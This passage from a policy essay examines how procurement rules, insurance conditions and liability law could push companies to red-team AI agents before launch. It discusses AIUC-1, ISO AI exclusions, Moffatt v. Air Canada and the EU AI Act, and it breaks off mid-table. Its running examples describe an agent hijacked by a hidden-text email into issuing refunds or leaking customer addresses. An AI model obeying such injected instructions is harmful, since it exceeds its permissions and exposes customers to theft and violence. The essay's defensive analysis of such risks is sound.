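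Two other results in the survey suggest that many businesses treat the certificate as something to get when a customer asks for it. While 24% of businesses reported having all five kinds of protection, only 5% held the certificate, so most of those with the protections didn't have one. Among small businesses, the share with a certificate more than doubled in a year, while the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%. The certificate doesn't require such an assessment, and different businesses may account for the two changes. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a supplier with a new certificate has become more careful in general.

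FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies, is a closer precedent for testing. It lets agencies reuse one assessment instead of each doing their own, and buyers of AI agents could save money the same way. But like a SOC 2 report, an assessment of a cloud service doesn't show whether an agent running on it would obey the white-text email. The number of approved services also wouldn't be good evidence of the programme's effect, because companies that already had strong security would find it easiest to apply.

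Some evidence suggests that purchasing rules make suppliers obtain certificates, but the evidence that the rules make products safer is weaker. This is another reason to make payment depend on test results, which a vendor can't get by filling in a form.

### Small buyers

The kitchen equipment shop lacks the US government's bargaining power, so if it sent its vendor the model clause, the vendor would probably refuse or not reply. Few small businesses ask their suppliers about security. According to DSIT and the Home Office, 12% of businesses with fewer than ten employees had reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 22% of small businesses, 30% of medium ones and 48% of large ones. A review may consist only of a questionnaire, so the share of businesses that test what they buy is presumably lower.

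Only 6% of all businesses had looked further along the supply chain, where the shop would find the company that trained its agent's model. A business that checks only the vendor could miss a change in the model that alters how its agent treats hostile emails.

Small buyers could share the cost of testing. If 200 shops use the same refund template, a trade association could commission a $60,000 test of it for $300 a shop. Each shop would still have to test its own settings, because one with a $500 refund cap has more to lose than one with a $100 cap. The vendor would also have to cooperate, but it has more reason to do so for 200 customers than for one.

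Smaller customers may also benefit from larger customers' demands. Once a vendor has built a way for federal agencies to test its agents, offering the same access to everyone costs little. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens, and a vendor could limit the feature to its most expensive plan. In the meantime, a small shop can pay monthly so that it is free to leave, and set its own limits in the payment system without the vendor's agreement.

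### Agents that nobody buys

A condition of purchase doesn't cover agents that a vendor adds to software the buyer already has under contract. If a company signs a three-year contract for customer-management software, and two months later the vendor adds an agent that can email customers, the contract won't come up for renewal for another 34 months. M-25-22 has the same weakness because it applies to existing federal contracts only when an agency extends them. GSA's clause is a little better because contracting officers can add it to existing contracts, though they don't have to. A buyer can address this in the original contract by requiring the vendor to leave any new agent switched off until the buyer has tested it.

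Purchase conditions can also fail to cover agents that a supplier uses in its own work. GSA's clause doesn't normally apply to AI that a contractor uses internally if the government doesn't receive or access it. A private buyer might want wider terms, because if its accounting firm lets an agent read the buyer's invoices, an invoice with malicious instructions could do damage even though the buyer never bought an agent.

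Employees can also build agents without any contract. Someone who pays $30 a month for an agent platform with a company card will rarely hear from the purchasing office, and an agent written by the company's own engineers may not require a purchase at all. But most of these agents need a login before they can do much harm, so the company can require testing at that point. Whoever runs the payment system or the customer database can refuse an agent access until it has passed its tests.

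## Making testing a condition of insurance

An insurer that covers an agent pays when the agent fails and earns nothing extra from an early launch, so it has more reason to insist on a test than the vendor or the buyer's managers do. But American insurers have responded to AI mainly by excluding AI-related losses from their policies. A few companies sell insurance for agents, and the best-known standard used for this insurance requires frequent adversarial tests, but it doesn't clearly require an outside party to run one before launch.

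### How an insurer can influence testing

Suppose the large retailer asks an insurer to cover its refund agent. The insurer could refuse, which can stop an activity. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers withdrew war-risk cover for a contested strait in March 2026, leaving shipowners with too much at stake to sail through it. The insurer could also charge more for an untested agent. It could set a coverage condition, something the retailer must do before the insurer will issue the policy or pay a claim, such as getting the agent through 300 adversarial runs before launch. Or it could exclude AI, covering the retailer for fires and falls but not for what its agent does.

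Exclusions can give a company more reason to test, because it then bears the whole loss itself. Ordinary insurance that doesn't require testing weakens that incentive. If a policy pays the first $5 million of a $10 million failure, a test that would have saved the retailer $300,000 in expected losses now saves it only $150,000, and the insurer saves the rest. But an exclusion isn't a good substitute for requiring tests, since a company that can't pay for a large loss may ignore the risk, and the victims then get nothing.

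### One loss under four policies

Suppose a thief's email gets the retailer's agent to send out 40,000 customers' addresses, and a violent man uses one of them to find and injure his former wife. The retailer has four kinds of policy it might claim on:

| Part of the loss | Policy | Why the insurer might refuse to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the leak and notifying customers | Cyber | Nobody broke in, because the agent sent the addresses using its own login |
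| A claim by a smaller shop that pays the retailer to handle its returns | Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | The policy excludes AI, or defines the insured service too narrowly |
| The injured woman's claim | General liability, which covers injury and property damage | The policy excludes generative AI or leaked data |
| A lawsuit by shareholders over the launch of an untested agent | Directors' and officers' liability | The policy excludes claims involving AI |

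The outcome depends on each policy's wording, and the retailer might win some of these arguments. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that cyber policies and errors and omissions policies for technology companies used to cover AI losses implicitly, because they covered leaks regardless of cause. Many still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. According to an industry report cited in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to agents comes from policies that weren't designed for autonomous systems.

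A loss without an attacker could easily be left uncovered by all four policies. If the agent misreads the returns policy after a model update and overpays honest customers by $500,000 in a weekend, there is no break-in, no client, no injury and probably no shareholder lawsuit. Crime insurance may not help either, because nobody stole anything. The retailer would probably have to pay for this kind of failure itself, and ordinary functional evaluation is the best protection against it.

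### Exclusions for generative AI

Most American insurers use standard forms from ISO, part of the data company Verisk, for their general liability policies. Such forms underpin about 82% of the country's property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. ISO's first exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. One narrower exclusion applies only to advertising injury, and another only to products and finished work.

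*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reports that the exclusions define generative AI as a system or model trained on data that can "create content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. The exclusions only require that the loss arise out of generative AI, so a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that job. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects court disputes over the new exclusions.

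Nobody seems to know how many insurers use the forms. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write them, didn't know when interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The best substitute comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors and counted filings with state regulators. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the company found 4,078 records by 31 July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and that 2,369 were already in force.

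Each of those records covers one state, so an insurer that files everywhere can account for 50 of them, and about 82 nationwide filings could produce the entire total. A filing only gives an insurer permission to use a form, as Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains, and the insurer may keep the form in reserve for risky customers. The records therefore don't count policies, although the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, implies that they do. The article does establish that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April.

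The ISO exclusions also matter less for the refund agent than the publicity suggests, because most of what it can lose is money and data, which general liability policies mostly don't cover. Exclusions in other policies could matter more. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that they are spreading through errors and omissions policies, and in 2025 Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and professional policies. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed between January and 21 April 2026 were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company has used up its ordinary cover. The same data includes 358 filings for directors' policies and 342 for professional ones, but these appear to cover exclusions of every kind, from war to industrial chemicals.

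None of this rewards a company for testing. A blanket exclusion applies equally to an agent that has survived 5,800 attacks and one that nobody has tried to misuse. That may change, because the analysts behind the filing data expect insurers to start restoring cover for AI use that is "disclosed and auditable". An exclusion with that exception would make disclosure and auditability conditions of cover. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, has also called for a more nuanced approach and warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh is an insurance broker and earns money when there is cover to sell, but Doyle's complaint is reasonable.

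### Cover written for AI

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling AI liability cover in 2025 with the backing of insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share unusual risks. Armilla's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company assesses how likely a model is to get worse and pays compensation if it does. Both companies examine the AI before they insure it. But a model can remain accurate and still follow malicious instructions in an email, so a buyer should ask whether the examination included such attacks.

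Other insurers are adding AI cover to existing products. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports the latest step in a rollout that the insurer CFC announced in June. This cover is for intellectual property disputes, so it wouldn't help the retailer with refunds.

As of August, admitted insurers still offered no product to replace the coverage that the ISO exclusions remove, according to Trades Coverage. The state licenses admitted insurers, reviews their policy forms, and usually guarantees some claims if an insurer fails. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, companies could already buy separate cyber insurance, but a contractor who loses AI coverage today has to turn to specialist insurers, if any will take the risk.

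The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, ties its insurance most closely to testing. It publishes AIUC-1, the agent standard that includes quarterly test attacks, and arranges cover for agents that meet it. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to be covered by such a policy. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC sets the terms and earns commission, while a licensed insurer such as Beazley issues the policy and pays the claims.

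### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC sent its full standard to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026 with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. It has 51 requirements, and six of them call for tests by a third party:

| What the testers try | Who tests | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, other hostile inputs and simulated malicious tool use | Third party | At least quarterly |
| Getting the agent to take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data | Third party | At least every 3 months |
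| Getting harmful, out-of-scope or other high-risk answers (three requirements) | Third party | At least every 3 months |
| Getting invented answers | Third party | At least every 3 months |
| A range of risks, before deployment | The company itself | When a change needs formal approval |

The first two rows would cover the white-text email and the $400 refund claimed in four parts. They are stricter than the most similar requirement, which comes from the security standards body HITRUST. That requirement calls for assessments at least once a year and gives red teaming as one example.

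Only the last row concerns the order of testing and launch, and its requirement is the weakest. The company runs this test itself, and adversarial prompts are only an example of what the test might include. Another requirement has the company document which changes need approval. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written for ElevenLabs, Limebear says the outside tests run against the "production system". Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation, points out that an agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. But certification takes four to eight weeks, and the requirements don't stop a company from serving customers in the meantime.

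AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself and issues the certificate after outside auditors check the applicant's controls. Schellman was the first of these auditors, and BSI, the British standards organisation, is another. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors and earns commission on the insurance. Critics quoted by Mindgard, which sells adversarial testing and so has its own interest here, compare this to credit rating agencies, which issuers paid to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money when insured agents fail. That is partly true, because their commission shrinks after bad years, but they would lose much more if they had to pay the claims.

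At least four companies have announced certificates: ElevenLabs, Intercom, the coding platform Lovable and the Italian property site Immobiliare.it. A reliable total is hard to find, and the number with insurance is even less clear. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that cover comes with the certificate, while Mindgard describes it as a separate product that a company may buy afterwards, so a customer relying on the cover should ask to see the policy.

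ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Limebear doesn't say how many tests they failed, although the process produces pass and fail rates and the certified company receives a full report. One certificate also can't show how every agent would perform on a platform with more than three million of them. Immobiliare.it had its own agent certified in four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. If those figures are typical, certification needn't delay a launch by much.

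AIUC acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured. In its example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, AIUC wants much the same evidence as the kitchen shop would gather, including an independent test of whether the rules can be broken. It leaves the decision about the remaining risk to the institution.

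AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, according to Mindgard. A buyer whose contract requires certification should settle in advance whether the agent must be taken out of use if it fails, and an insured company should ask whether its cover continues after a failed test.

### Why a discount rarely changes the order

Public prices for agent insurance are hard to find, so this example uses an assumed annual premium of 3% of the amount insured. At that rate, a policy with a $5 million limit costs the retailer $150,000 a year, and a 20% discount for testing would save it $30,000. Waiting four weeks costs the retailer $200,000 in lost gains, which is more than the full year's premium.

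A bigger discount might be justified. With the earlier assumptions, the retailer has a 5% chance of a $10 million failure, so the insurer can expect to pay out 5% × $5 million, or $250,000 a year. A test that catches 60% of failures reduces this to $100,000. If competition forced the insurer to pass on the entire $150,000 it saves, the retailer would be in the same position as if it bore every loss itself:

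| Retailer's expected result over a year, compared with never testing | 20% discount | Insurer passes on everything it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, then launch | $80,000 worse | $40,000 better |
| Launch, then test in the first four weeks | $106,000 better | $217,000 better |

The discount starts when the agent passes, so a retailer that launches before testing loses only four weeks of it, or about $2,300 at 20%. Discounts can lead a company to test, but rarely before launch, unless the test fits into time the company would have spent waiting anyway.

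The same figures show why an insurer might prefer to make testing a condition of coverage. At a premium of $150,000, it loses an average of $100,000 a year on the untested agent and makes $50,000, before expenses, on the tested one. An insurer that knew this would refuse to cover the untested agent or charge well over 5%.

A testing condition isn't enough either if the retailer can choose to go without insurance. Suppose the policy covers the agent only from the day it passes its tests. A retailer that launches four weeks earlier gains $200,000 and takes on about $19,000 of expected loss that the insurer would otherwise have paid, so it will probably launch uninsured.

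### When customers or lenders demand cover

That changes when someone else requires the vendor to be insured. According to CSIS, it is "utterly routine" for businesses to refuse suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant cover. Loan agreements often require borrowers to stay insured too. If the retailer's contract requires cover for the vendor's agent from its first day, and the insurer won't start cover until the agent has passed testing, the vendor can't earn fees by launching early. It then has the same reason to test first as under the model purchasing clause.

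This works only if the customer asks for the right insurance. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that public agencies and other project owners still assume a standard general liability policy gives broad protection. A contractor whose policy excludes AI may appear to comply with the contract but have no cover for an AI error. The retailer should therefore ask for a policy that explicitly covers AI agents, and read its exclusions.

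The condition also needs a deadline for testing. Under a clause such as "The insured shall conduct regular adversarial testing", the vendor could launch in January and test in March. To prevent this, the clause could instead read, "Cover begins when the agent has passed the tests in the schedule, with the tools and permissions it will have in production."

Demand of this kind may be growing. Stan describes Lovable's certificate as aimed at procurement teams, who can block a purchase. But there seem to be no figures on how many contracts require insurance for agents, and the kitchen shop can't insist on it alone. For now, a coverage condition is most likely to affect vendors that sell to large companies, and least likely to affect companies that build agents for themselves.

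### What cyber insurers achieved

Insurers faced a similar problem with ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In 2020, claims and the cost of handling them equalled 73% of premiums on standalone American cyber policies, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years, according to the rating agency Fitch. Insurers raised prices sharply, and many began to turn away applicants that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity at login.

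Insurers' demands appear to have led companies to improve their defences. The security company Sophos surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders for a 2024 report, and 97% of those with cyber insurance said they had improved their defences to help their insurance position. About three-quarters said this had enabled them to get cover. Sophos sells such defences and respondents may have overstated their improvements, but even a much lower figure would suggest that the demands had an effect.

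It is less certain that the demands reduced losses. Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims in 2023. Organisations that used multi-factor authentication for all their important systems and remote logins were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack than those that didn't. Patchy use helped much less. Careful companies probably take other precautions too, so the true effect may be smaller.

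A condition of insurance can fail if the insurer doesn't check that it has been met. International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers concluded that only the company's firewall had this protection and sued to cancel the policy. The company agreed within two months. Travelers avoided paying, but its condition had not made anyone safer, because it discovered the problem only after the attack. An insurer that asks "Do you red-team your AI agents?" and accepts a ticked box will have the same trouble. It should ask for the test records before it issues the policy.

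Legal scholars have long disagreed about how well insurers can get their customers to reduce risk. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers are well placed to do it because they see many losses, know which precautions work, and can reward customers who take them. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that insurers usually lack the information or the incentive to do much of this. If an insurer pays to find out which tests prevent failures, its rivals can use the findings too. If it requires a difficult test, its customers can move to an insurer that doesn't. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore were similarly cautious about cyber insurance in 2020, partly because competition for customers limited what insurers could demand.

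Supporters can cite John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), which found that insurers had got some American police departments to change their policies and training, sometimes by threatening to withdraw cover. They can also point out that Woods and Moore wrote before insurers had fully reacted to ransomware. Abraham and Schwarcz's objection about competition still looks right, but competition matters less when every insurer is losing money at once, as many were in 2021.

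The ransomware episode suggests that insurers will insist on a precaution when losses are frequent and the precaution is cheap and easy to describe. Adversarial testing doesn't yet meet that description. Multi-factor authentication is much the same at every company, while a test of a refund agent has to fit the agent's tools and permissions and becomes outdated when the model changes. Companies could also adopt multi-factor authentication without interrupting their business or postponing $200,000 of gains. The precedent is therefore better evidence that insurers can get companies to take precautions than that they can get them to delay deployment.

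### Thin data and shared models

Before an insurer can reward good tests, it has to know which ones work. If testing cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%, the insurer would need to follow about 600 companies with tested agents and 600 with untested ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 50 of each, it would expect one claim from the companies with tested agents and two or three from the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers would have replaced the models by the time the insurer had enough claims.

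AIUC has suggested that financial institutions use a common system to classify incidents and near misses, recording what failed and which control limited the loss. That would help insurers learn faster, especially if the records also included agents that hadn't failed. Until such records exist, insurers will set prices mostly by judgement.

Shared models create a worse problem. Insurers can cover house fires because a fire in one city rarely starts a fire in another. Most widely used agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so one new attack or bad update could cause hundreds of failures in the same week.

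Suppose an insurer covers 200 tested agents for $5 million each and collects $30 million a year in premiums. If each agent has a 2% chance of a claim each year, the insurer expects four claims a year, or $20 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten claims is about 1 in 400. But if a third of the agents use the same model, and an attack on that model causes a full loss at all 67 of them, the insurer owes $335 million, or about 11 years of premiums.

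This can happen without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics company Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss.

Testing each agent separately may not reduce this risk much. All 67 agents could have passed the same test, run by the same testers, and still share a weakness the test didn't cover. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". An insurer can protect itself by limiting how many agents it covers on any one model, or by capping its total payout for a single event. A cap, though, would leave customers without full payment when they all needed to claim.

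A limit that doesn't depend on the model protects everyone better. If each retailer's payment system caps payouts at $20,000 a day, an attack that works on all 67 agents costs at most $1.34 million a day in refunds, plus losses from anything the agents leak. An insurer can check the cap in an afternoon, and the retailer can set it without delaying the launch. A sensible insurer would probably require the cap first and the adversarial test as well.

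## Liability law and legal duties to test

A company's liability insurance pays only for losses the company would otherwise have to pay itself. If the law doesn't hold the company liable for harm its agent does, neither the company nor its insurer gains much from testing the agent. Courts and legislatures have made it harder for companies to avoid liability, but lawsuits come after the harm, and they mostly give companies a reason to test at some point rather than specifically before launch. The European Union's AI Act requires testing before launch, but only for certain uses and only from December 2027.

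### Negligence and the missing test

Suppose again that a thief's email makes the large retailer's agent leak customers' addresses, and a violent man uses one to find and injure his former wife. She could sue the retailer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises that state's rule as holding people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The standard of care, which is the level of caution a court expects, is still unsettled for AI agents. She would have to show that a careful company would have tested the agent and that the test would have found the fault.

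In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that loss. American judges sometimes use this formula. It matches the retailer's decision rule, except that the court counts everyone's losses and not just the retailer's. With the earlier figures, a test and a four-week delay cost $260,000 and prevent $300,000 of expected loss, so never testing would be negligent under this formula.

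Launching first and testing within the month might not be negligent, because delaying the launch would have cost far more than the expected loss it would have prevented. Courts seldom calculate this precisely, and a jury that has just heard from the injured person may not be persuaded by the calculation. But under Hand's formula, negligence law requires many companies to test soon after launch rather than before it.

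Her lawyers would probably do better to point to a cheaper precaution. A rule allowing the agent to reply only to the email address on the order would have cost very little and stopped the leak. The company would find it much harder to defend omitting that rule than launching before running a $60,000 test. Negligence law may therefore encourage tight permissions more than it encourages adversarial testing.

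The retailer couldn't escape liability by showing that its competitors don't test either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand ruled against the owners of tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which recommends red teaming, would help the woman show what a careful company does.

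To prove causation in an ordinary case, the injured person has to show that the test would more likely than not have found the fault. If a standard test catches 60% of faults like this one, she can do that, and the retailer may owe her full compensation. If it catches 40%, the retailer owes her nothing for skipping it, even though such tests would prevent many injuries. Hidden instructions in an email are a well-known attack, so she would have a good chance of proving causation, but someone hurt by a more unusual fault might not.

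### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. A court can find an agent defective without having to decide whether skipping the test was unreasonable. This should give manufacturers a stronger reason to look for faults than negligence law does, because they also pay for the ones a reasonable test would miss. In the United States, strict liability differs less from negligence than this suggests, because courts often call a design defective only if a safer one was available at a reasonable cost. Deciding that involves much of the same analysis as a negligence case.

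American courts also haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead in May 2025. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and the counts include two product liability claims and two negligence claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. A judgment in that case could help settle whether software, including agents, is a product.

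American product liability law mostly leaves purely financial losses to contract law, so it would matter for an agent that recommends drug doses but hardly at all for one that overpays refunds.

### When nobody sues, or nobody can pay

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why the threat of lawsuits may not make companies careful enough. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. Testing the retailer's agent would save a vendor worth $2 million at most 5% × 60% × $2 million, or $60,000. That just covers the price of the test, but not the fees the vendor loses by waiting.

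Victims may also be unable to trace the harm. The injured woman may never learn how her former husband found her, and the retailer may not know that its agent leaked anything. Many of the companies in EMA's survey couldn't easily have checked for such a leak.

Some victims lose too little to make suing worthwhile. If an AI agent wrongly refuses a $20 refund to 40,000 customers, they lose $800,000 in total, but few would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action can combine such claims, though many American consumer contracts forbid class actions and require each customer to use private arbitration.

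The effects of these problems multiply. If the retailer could pay only half of a very large loss, and victims sue successfully 40% of the time, it can expect to bear 20% of the harm, just under the roughly 22% at which it would start testing.

Shavell saw a case for regulating safety in advance when those who cause harm might be unable to pay for it or might escape suit. He also saw advantages in liability, because companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and courts need to act only when something has gone wrong. He concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. That seems right for AI agents, because a regulator would struggle to write one test that suited both a refund agent and a coding agent.

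### Contract caps and indemnities

Contracts decide how the developer, vendor and deployer divide a loss among themselves. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the vendor charges the retailer $8,000 a week, the cap is $416,000, or about 4% of a $10 million loss.

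With that cap, a $60,000 test saves the vendor 5% × 60% × $416,000, or about $12,500, in expected liability to the retailer. Even if testing caused no delay, the cap would have to be about $2 million for the test to cover its cost. The vendor probably can't recover much of the loss from the model's developer, since developers' standard terms usually also cap liability.

A large buyer can negotiate for an indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover the buyer's losses from certain claims, such as lawsuits by customers whose data the agent leaked. The vendor could fairly reply that the buyer chose the agent's permissions. A sensible compromise is for the vendor to pay when the agent fails in the configuration both sides tested, and for the buyer to pay when the failure depends on access it added later. This gives each side a reason to be careful about the part it controls.

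The injured woman signed nothing, so none of this binds her. A liability cap between the retailer and the vendor affects which of them ends up paying her, and can leave her with nothing if that company is insolvent.

### Blaming the AI

The retailer might argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

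Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including 651 in damages.

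The tribunal didn't discuss what testing a careful airline would have done, and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them, so a better-prepared company might win on that point. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to colleagues, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

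Still, the reasoning seems at least as strong for an agent that pays out money itself, since the company also gave it the means to pay. The failure was also easy to find. In an afternoon, an employee could have asked the chatbot about each of the airline's policies and checked its answers against the list. That check is a functional evaluation, and an adversarial test might have missed the error.

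A California law, AB 316, has barred the same argument since 1 January 2026. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another company.

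AB 316 makes test results more useful in court, though it doesn't require anyone to test. A retailer whose agent withstood 300 common attacks can argue more convincingly that it couldn't have foreseen an unusual one, while a retailer that never tested its agent against the white-text email will have trouble calling that attack unforeseeable.

### Suing the vendor

The best-known American case on a vendor's liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, arguing that it was their "agent". The word here has its legal meaning of anyone who acts on another's behalf and does not refer to AI agents.

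The court rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In June 2026 the court also let disability claims go ahead. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, these claims allege that the software may use signals such as employment gaps, which can correlate with illness.

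These rulings only allow the claims against Workday to proceed. No court has yet decided that its software discriminated against anyone. The rulings also depend on discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents, so a shopper who lost a refund couldn't use the same theory against the maker of a refund agent.

The case could still be expensive. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court approved notice to a group that could include millions of applicants and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. The law firm expects further claims against employers and arguments over indemnities. A vendor therefore has good reason to compare a hiring agent's rejection rates across age and other groups before selling it.

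There seems to be no published ruling from 2025 or 2026 on who pays when a business's AI agent causes a loss by acting on its own in production. The chatbot in *Moffatt* only gave advice, and *Mobley* concerns screening software, so lawyers who advise on agents are reasoning by analogy.

### The same leak in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes claims easier for individuals but not for businesses. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and one that substantially modifies someone else's product can too. A retailer whose engineers built the refund agent would therefore be a manufacturer, while one that rented it and set the refund cap probably wouldn't. The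 maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this may include the model's developer.

The injured woman would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. But once she had shown that her claim was plausible, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records, while protecting trade secrets. The court would presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to disclose that evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

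She would also benefit from a presumption if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she could show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer could try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it couldn't reduce what it owed her by blaming the thief or citing a contract.

A good test record alone wouldn't protect a vendor from liability. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Running 300 attacks and finding nothing doesn't prove that nobody could have found it. Researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022, so few vendors could use this defence for the white-text email. A vendor also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from a software update under the vendor's control.

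The limits on which damage is covered matter more for business agents than any of these rules. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and only individuals have a right to compensation. PocketOS couldn't have used it to claim for its deleted database. A leak alone isn't covered either, because it doesn't destroy or corrupt the data.

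| Loss from the leak | California | An EU country |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's injuries | Negligence claim against the retailer, and perhaps the vendor | The same, plus a claim against the manufacturer if she can show the leak was a defect |
| Other customers' exposed addresses | Hard to claim without a provable loss | Possible claim under data protection law, including for distress |
| Losses of a smaller shop whose returns the retailer handles | Mainly a contract claim, up to any cap | The same, because the directive excludes businesses |
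| The retailer's own costs | Contract claim against the vendor, up to $416,000 | The same |

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over a company's fault. It would have made companies disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone whose only loss is financial still has to prove fault under national law, usually without seeing how the agent works.

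### The EU's duty to test high-risk systems

The AI Act is the clearest example of a law that puts testing first. The European Commission's online text of *Article 9* requires companies to test high-risk systems before they go on the market or into service. Companies must also set the metrics and thresholds in advance, as a good release gate would. The tests must check that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including cybersecurity, so some adversarial testing seems necessary. But companies choose their own thresholds, and regulators may find it hard to challenge lenient ones.

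The Act splits duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
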